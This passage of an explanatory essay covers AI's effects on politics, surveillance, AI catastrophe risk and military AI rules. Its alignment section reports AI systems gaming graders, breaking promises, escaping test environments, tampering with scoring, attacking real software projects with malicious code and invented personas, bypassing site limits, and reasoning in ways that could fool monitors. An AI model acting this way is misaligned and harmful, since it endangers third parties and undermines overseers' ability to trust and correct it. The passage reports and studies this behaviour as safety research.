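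Changing an opinion is also different from getting somebody to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Filling a conversation with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to win signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, so a campaign might gain more by using a chatbot to turn out its own voters than to convert the other side's. But voting takes more effort than signing a petition, and voters, unlike the participants, would not be paid to talk to a chatbot.

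A chatbot that changes few minds could still matter if it does better than the advertisements campaigns now pay for. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared the two in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a video advertisement. The advertisement lasted a minute at most, whereas the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. Some of the advantage may therefore come from holding people's attention for longer, which is difficult outside an experiment.

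### The dispute over AI misinformation

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. False stories were already plentiful before AI, yet most people saw few of them, and those who read many had mostly gone looking for stories that suited their views. Producing more false stories does not give people more time to read them. Anyone who wants a larger audience for a false story needs followers, advertising money or a famous person to repeat it, and AI does not automatically provide these.

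*Don't Panic Yet*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes fears about AI and elections as part of a long cycle of panics about new technologies. It argues that attention to AI distracts from larger threats to elections, such as rules that stop people from voting.

The 2024 American election supports this view. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that voters in New Hampshire received a call that faked Joe Biden's voice, but the flood of AI falsehoods many experts expected never came. The most successful AI images repeated stories that were already circulating. For example, pictures of animal abuse spread after Trump and his running mate falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants were eating pets. Yet Daniel Schiff, a technology policy scholar at Purdue University, thought that warnings and new safeguards had helped limit the harm. If so, the lack of a flood of falsehoods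 is weaker evidence that the warnings were unnecessary.

The persuasion researchers accept much of the argument about reach. The Oxford Internet Institute, where several of them work, says the effect in real life may depend on whether people will hold long political conversations. Some may refuse once they learn who or what is contacting them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot trying to change their minds, and describes one penalty for using AI and another for trying to persuade.

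The argument is much less convincing when voters start the conversation themselves. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) describes a survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. Campaign groups on the left and right now study how chatbots describe candidates and how to change those descriptions. The company that runs the chatbot has far more control than these groups. It could decide which positions the chatbot will produce arguments for, and it already has the audience that an ordinary forger lacks.

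Falsehoods can also do damage when nobody believes them. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told AFP that people might start to doubt everything and dismiss real footage as another forgery, according to The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*. Scholars call a politician's gain from this doubt the "liar's dividend". Schiff and two colleagues, Kaylyn Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested it by showing more than 15,000 Americans reports of real political scandals. Politicians who falsely dismissed a written report as misinformation kept more support than those who said nothing, but the same claim did not help when the report was a video. Forged video has improved greatly since then, so the claim may now work better against video.

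### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, began publishing counts of AI advertisements in May 2026. The figures below come from its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and from later counts in NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) and UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*.

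| Count | AI advertisements | Money spent promoting them | Share with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| October | 220 | More than $137 million | 73% |
| Final | Nearly 300 | More than $187 million | Most |

The project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. It considers its 2026 figures an undercount because good AI footage is hard to spot. But Digiday's *The midterm elections offer a window into media buying for '28* (2026) puts all political advertising in the two-year cycle at $12.06 billion, so $187 million is only about 1.6% of the total.

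More than 90% of the money supported Republicans. Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026) explains that some advertisements presented invented scenes as real, while others only touched up ordinary footage. Several were too absurd to fool many people, including one that showed the Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed plotting with his allies inside a Trojan horse. A missing disclaimer therefore does not prove that an advertisement deceived anyone or broke the law.

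Many of the candidates the advertisements favoured lost. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) quotes strategists from both parties who found them neither decisive nor memorable. Their impressions are some evidence, but the election results don't show what effect the advertisements had. Republicans did badly across the country, and their candidates might have lost by more without AI. Campaigns that were already in trouble may also have been more willing to use it.

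A single race provides little evidence of how an advertisement affects votes. The Texas Republican Ken Paxton won his Senate primary after an advertisement showed his rival dancing with a Democrat, then lost the general election after releasing several deepfakes of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to run an advertisement in randomly chosen areas, withhold it from others and compare the results.

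### Whether labels work

By June 2026 more than 30 US states regulated AI in political advertising, and disclaimers were the most common requirement, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Congress has passed no such law. Platform policies differ. YouTube requires advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic people and events in campaign advertisements, while X leaves advertisers to follow whatever law applies.

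State disclosure laws do not seem to have made campaigns more open about using AI. Boston 25 News' *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that 29% of AI advertisements carried a disclaimer in states with disclosure laws, compared with 32% in states without them. The comparison is rough, because some laws cover only deepfakes of candidates and others may have taken effect after an advertisement ran. Enforcement can also be slow. OPB (2026) reported in July that Oregon was still investigating a candidate's AI videos under its disclosure law after he had lost his primary.

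Even a campaign that obeys the law can make the label easy to miss. In one of Paxton's videos of Talarico, the label appeared for three seconds. Scott Brennen and his team at New York University showed people advertisements for fictional candidates, either with the labels required by Florida or Michigan or with no label. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*, Brennen says that many viewers did not notice the labels and that the effects were small. The labels lowered people's opinion of the candidate who had used AI, mainly when that candidate belonged to their own party or had no party. Disclosure therefore slightly hurts an honest campaign, and a campaign can avoid that harm by hiding its use of AI, as long as nobody catches it.

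Labels also do little to make AI-written messages less persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which messages were just as persuasive when readers knew that AI had written them. This is not very surprising, since a label shows who made a message but not whether it is true. Labelling some content may also make the rest look more trustworthy. In experiments with false headlines, people were more likely to believe the unmarked ones when others carried a warning.

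To create a provenance mark, a camera or editing program attaches a record of where a picture came from and what changes people made, then signs the record with a secret digital key. The signature depends on the file's exact contents, so if someone later alters a face, the signature no longer matches and software can warn the viewer. Some AI companies also hide a faint pattern in the pictures their models produce, which a detector can find later.

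A forger can avoid watermarks by using a model that doesn't add them, and can remove a signed provenance record by taking a screenshot. Most authentic pictures have no such record either, so a missing one is weak evidence of forgery. Provenance records are more useful for showing that a journalist's footage is real, which makes them a better response to the liar's dividend than to forgery. The records help only if platforms keep them in uploaded files and show them to viewers.

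The law could require platforms to preserve provenance records. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, though it leaves them considerable choice about how. Critics object that such rules let officials and companies decide which political speech is acceptable. In 2025 a federal judge in the United States struck down, on free-speech grounds, a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. A duty to preserve provenance records interferes less with speech than a duty to remove false content, because nobody has to judge what is true.

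### Surveillance and repression

Governments used to need many people to watch their opponents. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees in a country of 16 million, but they could not listen to every telephone call. Employees can also leak secrets or refuse orders. Software that recognises faces, transcribes calls and searches messages reduces the number of people whose loyalty a ruler needs. Carvalho's worry about owners who no longer need workers applies to such rulers too.

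The best evidence comes from China, where the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments bought more facial-recognition software after protests. In places that had bought more of the software, weather that normally brings out protesters later led to less unrest. The companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software, so repression and innovation supported each other. The software's effect is hard to isolate completely, because a government that buys it may tighten control in other ways at the same time.

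AI could also mislead the rulers who use it. Farrell and two other political scientists, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, have argued that people who fear surveillance hide what they think. A system trained on their behaviour may then make them appear as loyal as the ruler hopes. This could also harm the ruler's opponents, since a government that misreads its people may arrest more of them.

Democracies face a different problem because they use the same tools against ordinary crime. Suppose police scan 100,000 faces at a stadium where ten wanted people are present. If the system recognises nine of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it also produces about 100 false alerts. If officers stopped everyone flagged, only about 8% of those stopped would be wanted. A dictatorship may want everyone to feel watched, but a democratic police force has to justify stopping the other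 92%.

Scholars who want limits on state surveillance usually ask for a ban on the most dangerous uses and a judge's approval for the rest. Both measures restrain only a government that obeys its courts. The European Union's AI Act uses both. It bans scoring people on their social behaviour where this leads to unfair treatment, and it generally bars police from using live facial recognition in public places. Police can still use it to find a missing person, prevent a terrorist attack or locate a suspect in certain serious crimes, if a court or an independent authority approves. Critics think these exceptions are too wide, because a city must install the cameras before police can use them in an emergency, and a later government could use the cameras for something else. Police reply that a complete ban would prevent them from finding an abducted child.

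### Checking the software that officials use

Officials can harm people with software without wishing to repress anyone. In the 2010s, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual tax records, spreading the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The scheme would treat them as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when they earned nothing, and would demand money back. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people in this way.

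This system was easy to explain, unlike the complex ones that political scientists often worry about. The government caused much of the harm by making people disprove debts it had not proved. More complex software adds the problem of hidden criteria. One of the Dutch tax authority's risk-scoring models took account of whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

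An audit can detect this kind of bias without explaining every calculation. Auditors can submit pairs of claims that are identical except for nationality and check whether the scores differ. This test misses indirect bias, such as when a system relies on postcodes where many immigrants live. Auditors therefore also compare how often the system wrongly flags people in each group. If it flags 20 of every 1,000 honest citizens and 60 of every 1,000 honest foreigners, honest foreigners are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged, whatever information the system uses.

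Agencies and suppliers may resist audits by citing security or trade secrets, so auditors need a legal right to see the data. They also need someone to act on their findings. An audit would have stopped Robodebt only if it had covered the law as well as the software, and if ministers had been willing to listen.

### Using AI to help citizens deliberate

AI can also help large groups discuss politics, which is normally difficult when everyone wants to speak. Flanigan and colleagues give two examples, Taiwan's vTaiwan and Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine.

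vTaiwan has used a program called Polis, in which people post short statements and vote on other people's, but cannot reply to them. Software groups participants who vote alike and looks for statements that appeal to every group. In a simplified version, it multiplies the share of each group that agrees. Suppose one group has 70 members and another has 30. A statement that 90% of the large group and 10% of the small group support wins 66 votes, but its score is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement with 62% support in both groups wins 62 votes and scores 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.38. An ordinary vote would favour the first statement, while Polis would draw attention to the second.

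The Habermas Machine uses AI to draft a shared statement for a small group. Each member writes an opinion, and the AI proposes several statements, predicts how each member would rank them and selects one with broad predicted support. The members then criticise the statement, and the AI revises it. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The advantage was modest, but unlike a human mediator, the AI could serve many groups at once.

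The persuasive ability of chatbots, which worries the persuasion researchers, may also be used to make political opponents less hostile. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) assigned Democrats and Republicans to chatbots with different party identities and opinions, and reports that conversations defying partisan expectations reduced polarisation.

AI can give activists a way to speak when repression makes it too dangerous to do so in person. NED's *Leveraging AI for Democracy* (2024) describes a brutal crackdown in Belarus before the tightly controlled parliamentary elections of February 2024. The exiled opposition promoted an AI-generated candidate, which the police could not arrest.

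Deliberation tools still leave much power with whoever runs them. The organisers choose the question, and an AI model that summarises thousands of opinions could leave out a minority's views without anyone noticing. Publishing every contribution and letting participants reject the summary would reduce that risk. A government could still ignore what the participants agreed, and Taiwan's government has never bound itself to follow vTaiwan's conclusions.

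## The alignment account of catastrophe

A police force that scans faces at a stadium is using software that broadly does what the police want. Alignment researchers worry more about AI systems that do not do what their owners want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave their argument for catastrophe its most careful form in 2022, as a chain of premises that critics can attack one at a time. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, condenses the chain to four claims:

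1. Fairly soon, some AI systems will be capable enough to threaten humanity. They will pursue goals consistently over long periods and know that they are AI systems.
2. Some of these systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals.
3. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power in order to achieve their goals.
4. People will permanently lose control as a result, which would be an existential catastrophe.

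Each claim depends on the ones before it, so the conclusion is less likely than any single step. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have a 24% chance. Carlsmith first estimated the probability at about 5% by 2070, and later raised it to more than 10%.

Hadshar interviewed six researchers, all of whom already worked on existential risk, and judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". She found many AI systems that gamed the goals people set for them, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. Events in 2026 have added evidence on both points.

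### Systems that make and follow plans

Carlsmith's argument applies only to systems that can plan. A faulty calculator, for example, gives wrong answers but does not look for another way to reach them. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI from many services that each do a limited job. If he is right, companies have little reason to build systems that pursue a goal over a long time.

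Companies built them anyway, because customers want whole tasks done. In cybersecurity exercises described by Anthropic (2026), models worked alone on one challenge for 10 to 34 hours.

Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see language models as future self-motivated agents, and they could reply that a day of planning does not give a model any wants of its own. That is true, but the argument requires only a system that keeps choosing actions that serve some end, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. Current agents do this once somebody gives them a task, though they have not shown that they can pursue an end for years, across many situations, while people try to stop them.

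### Goals that training does not settle

Developers train a model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the model until the scores improve, rather than by specifying its goals directly. Training can therefore preserve any goal that earns high scores, whether or not the developers intended it.

Sometimes the score itself is wrong. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent scored more by circling, crashing and catching fire than it would have by finishing the race. In another case, a healthcare algorithm used patients' costs to measure how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients because of unequal access to care, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally ill white patients.

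Sometimes the score rewards the right thing, but the system learns to pursue something that merely accompanied success in training. In an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right and ignored the coin. In 2023, Hadshar found that such cases were few and open to interpretation.

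In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a more worrying possibility, that a model learns to aim for the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeker behaves just like a well-aligned model as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary testing cannot tell the two apart.

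Researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leaders by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers repeated the experiment with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run that included no safety training.

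| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so its honesty was fragile. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, that had been trained to cheat. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

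These results come from an older model without the safety training that companies add before release, so they do not show how strongly current products seek reward. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model may seek reward in some settings and not in others. Seeking reward is also not the same as seeking power. But the results do show that more training can move a model's aims away from its developers' aims while its scores keep improving.

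Developers can answer that bad training tasks are a fixable engineering problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives this some support. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations.

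But the company also describes how hard the repair work is. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of the tasks. Before that, it had produced tasks faster than it could check them, and human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

Language models have also weakened an older version of this premise, in which a machine misreads a request and does something absurd. Current models usually understand what people mean, but it is still uncertain whether they act on that understanding during a long and difficult task.

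### Why power helps with almost any goal

Money, access to computers and continued operation are useful for most purposes. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. Even if the robot places no value on its own survival, it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

Alex Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this claim in 2021. In a simplified case, an agent chooses between two paths. The first leads only to people switching it off, while the second lets it reach any of nine other outcomes. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, the top-ranked one is on the second path nine times out of ten, so under most possible goals the agent does better by keeping its options open.

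Training does not pick goals at random, however, and Turner has since warned against treating the proof as evidence about trained models. Many goals are also too modest to make much power worth seeking. A robot whose goal is to get coffee in ten minutes would gain little from conquering a country. Carlsmith's argument depends on AI systems having goals ambitious enough to make a great deal of power worth seeking, and nobody has found a model with such goals.

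In 2026 researchers found models that gathered resources and attacked outsiders to complete small tasks. The clearest case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. They deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

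In 10 of the runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

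In an earlier case, a model did reach other people's computers. A contractor's error connected one of Anthropic's own hacking exercises to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Along the way, it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for something it needed.

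Anthropic stresses that in its own four incidents the models had no goals beyond the assigned task and did not coordinate with one another. The absence of other goals offers limited reassurance, because Russell's robot has no other goal either. The finding about coordination does not extend to UK AISI's tests, where one agent left public offers of cooperation and later agents used accounts it had set up. However, UK AISI reports that none of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's systems, and staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert.

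Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude models had submitted forms on real websites when they should not have and worked around restrictions to reach data, including on sites run by US government agencies. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model seemed to be inventing example content for a task, not trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to discover it.

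Anthropic considers the harm from these cases minimal. Most resemble an overeager employee's conduct more than a bid for power. They fit a weak form of the premise, because the models treated restrictions as obstacles to the task, but they give little reason to expect models to seize power on a large scale.

### Whether people could correct such a system

When a technology fails, people usually notice and repair it. They lose control permanently only if they cannot do this, either because the system resists correction or because it hides what needs correcting.

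*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the October analysis of the British incident, examined whether better information would have stopped the attack. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Yet when they asked it directly, it needed only about four pieces to answer, more often than not, that the attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 trials.

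Five other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. Mythos 5 was still unusual. When Anthropic separately replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This matters for oversight because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept these arguments. Anthropic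 found that one such monitor would have missed the earlier Mythos 5 incident, though its newer live monitors and the filters on its public models would have caught it.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
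|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
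| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero rate is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because a more capable model might overcome the obstacles that stopped GPT-5.5. The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. When Anthropic recreated its own incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, always after stating that they were in a simulation.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better in the British exercises, which suggests that developers can correct this fault. But those models also suspected more often that they were in a test of alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models behave better in general or only when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was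 receiving were fabricated. It may have attacked because it believed nobody was there.

Højmark and colleagues explain why such suspicion could make correction harder. If developers punish a reward-seeker for bad behaviour, it may learn only that graders dislike that behaviour in that setting. It would then pass the next test with its underlying aim unchanged.

Some evidence counts against the catastrophe argument. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. The study directly tests something the argument predicts, but it covers only a few models, and a model that recognised the test might have behaved well for that reason.

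Scale is a further problem for the argument. One attentive programmer stopped the attack in July. To disempower humanity, an AI system would have to defeat banks, armies, power companies and other AI systems, many of which would be alert after the first serious attack. Alignment researchers reply that defenders will increasingly rely on AI too, perhaps from the same developers and with the same faults, and that a society that depends on these systems cannot easily switch them off. UK AISI described the margin between success and failure as narrow in several cases. Even so, the step from an attack on one software project to permanent control over everyone is much larger than any that researchers have observed.

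### Capability tests, safety thresholds and outside evaluators

Measuring what a model could do is a sensible first step, because the model might hide its aims. A dangerous-capability test gives a model a task such as breaking into a practice network, often with its safety filters off. A model that cannot do the task is safe in that respect, whatever its goals. One drawback, exposed by the July incident, is that testers have to give a possibly misaligned model the freedom to show its full ability. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, check that each exercise has a solution, state clearly what is out of bounds and watch the model as it works.

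Developer safety thresholds link test results to action. Anthropic introduced the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon or automating AI research. If a model approaches that ability, the developer must strengthen security and safeguards before going further. The approach suits people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive, because the costly measures apply only once tests show they are needed.

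The weakness of these policies is that each company sets its own thresholds, judges its own results and can rewrite the rules. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its original, unilateral promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Both changes reflect the competitive pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe.

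Outside evaluators can check a company's judgement, and Anthropic's experience shows why this is useful. In July 2026 it described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude had believed its targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased and that it had relied too much on what the model said it believed. It also admitted that its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since hired METR, an independent testing organisation, to investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. Evaluators still need the company's consent for such access, which is one reason some researchers want state-run testing and licensing.

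### Pauses and the Statement on Superintelligence

A conditional pause stops some activity until developers have met a stated condition. Anthropic did this on a small scale in August 2026. It suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and its riskier training tasks, then resumed most of them once it had added new monitoring. A company can pause for a few weeks without falling far behind its competitors. Anthropic wants longer pauses to rely on a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" that would slow the whole industry at once.

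In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer stopped. One problem was that the letter set a length of time when nobody could say whether six months of research would be enough.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the same organisation published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban, a red line in arms-control terms, would have no fixed end date. It would last until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Donald Trump's former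 strategist Steve Bannon.

The demand for a prohibition follows from the premise that the first serious failure could leave nobody able to intervene. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, and in that case they could not. People who think failures will stay small and repairable have much less reason to support a prohibition, which would delay new medicines and other benefits.

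Some critics accept the danger but doubt that the prohibition would work. Nobody knows in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a regulator would have to ban some measurable stand-in, such as training runs that use more than a certain amount of compute. A government that obeyed the ban could also lose out to one that secretly broke it.

Supporters compare the prohibition to the rules for new medicines, which require a company to show that a drug is safe before selling it. But a drug company can begin with a few volunteers and stop if they fall ill. If the alignment account is right, nobody could run an equally contained trial of a superintelligence. That would strengthen the case for a prohibition and make the scientific condition for lifting it much harder to meet.

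## Rules for military AI

Most of the rules that security scholars propose for military AI are far more modest than a ban on superintelligence. They range from an army testing its own weapons, answerable only to its own government, to treaties that dozens of governments would have to negotiate and find a way to enforce.

### National testing and review

A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions obliges countries that joined it to check whether international law would forbid the use of any new weapon they develop. The United States never ratified it but reviews its weapons anyway. Since 2012 the Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version required senior officials to approve most such weapons before development and again before troops received them. It permitted autonomous weapons but required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate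 levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

Suppose a drone built to hunt tanks makes 1,000 test flights over farmland and never attacks a tractor. The testers can be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule of thumb, that it would attack one on fewer than 3 in 1,000 flights. An army that launched 5,000 of these drones would therefore have to allow for up to about 15 destroyed tractors, assuming that conditions in the war resembled those in the tests.

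Testing is the easiest tool to adopt, because every army wants weapons that work, but secrecy weakens it. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviewers are. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that nobody has defined "appropriate levels", and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

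On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, Donald Trump gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. The directive had never had a fixed timetable for revision before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

There is a reasonable case for updating the directive. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. One of his examples was a planned space interceptor that would have to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch, leaving little time to get permission. But officials can use a yearly review to loosen rules as easily as to tighten them, and the Pentagon was in a hurry. It wanted to raise the budget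 of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year.

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January called for an "AI-first" force and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two accounts can both be true, because the official was describing current systems rather than the future ones in the doctrine. Those future systems may not be far off, since Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn and his officials have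 since set near-term deadlines for it, as reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the annual defence bill, which would write the policy's review process into law and say more about what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would log failures and near misses. Yet the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon had asked to cut the budget of its main testing office by two-thirds, so it could lack the staff to run the tests the law would require.

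The House committee's version was vaguer on most points, but it would go further by having the Pentagon extend the directive to software that plans missions and selects targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would close an important gap, because a rule about autonomous weapons can miss decision-support systems, which only recommend targets.

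### Confidence-building measures

National reviews do not reassure rivals who cannot see them. In *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre considered what rivals could tell each other or agree on without a treaty limiting their weapons. Horowitz later ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy.

The idea of confidence-building measures for military AI comes from the Cold War. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that war might come but wanted to avoid starting one by mistake. They set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1972 signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their warships. Confidence-building measures since then have generally involved sharing information, admitting inspectors or observers, setting rules of conduct, or limiting military operations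 and readiness for war.

Horowitz and Scharre list possible measures for AI, ranging from talks between academics to areas that autonomous systems may not enter. Many of these have few drawbacks, but even openness about testing carries a risk. If the United States explains how it tests military AI, its rivals may build safer systems, which will also fight better. A government therefore has to decide whether it wants its enemies' weapons to be more reliable.

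The record of such measures is mixed. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, and dangerous encounters continued. India and China had several agreements about their disputed border, and soldiers still died there in 2020. But both sides mostly kept their agreement not to use firearms, which probably limited the number of deaths.

### How two uncrewed vessels could avoid a fight

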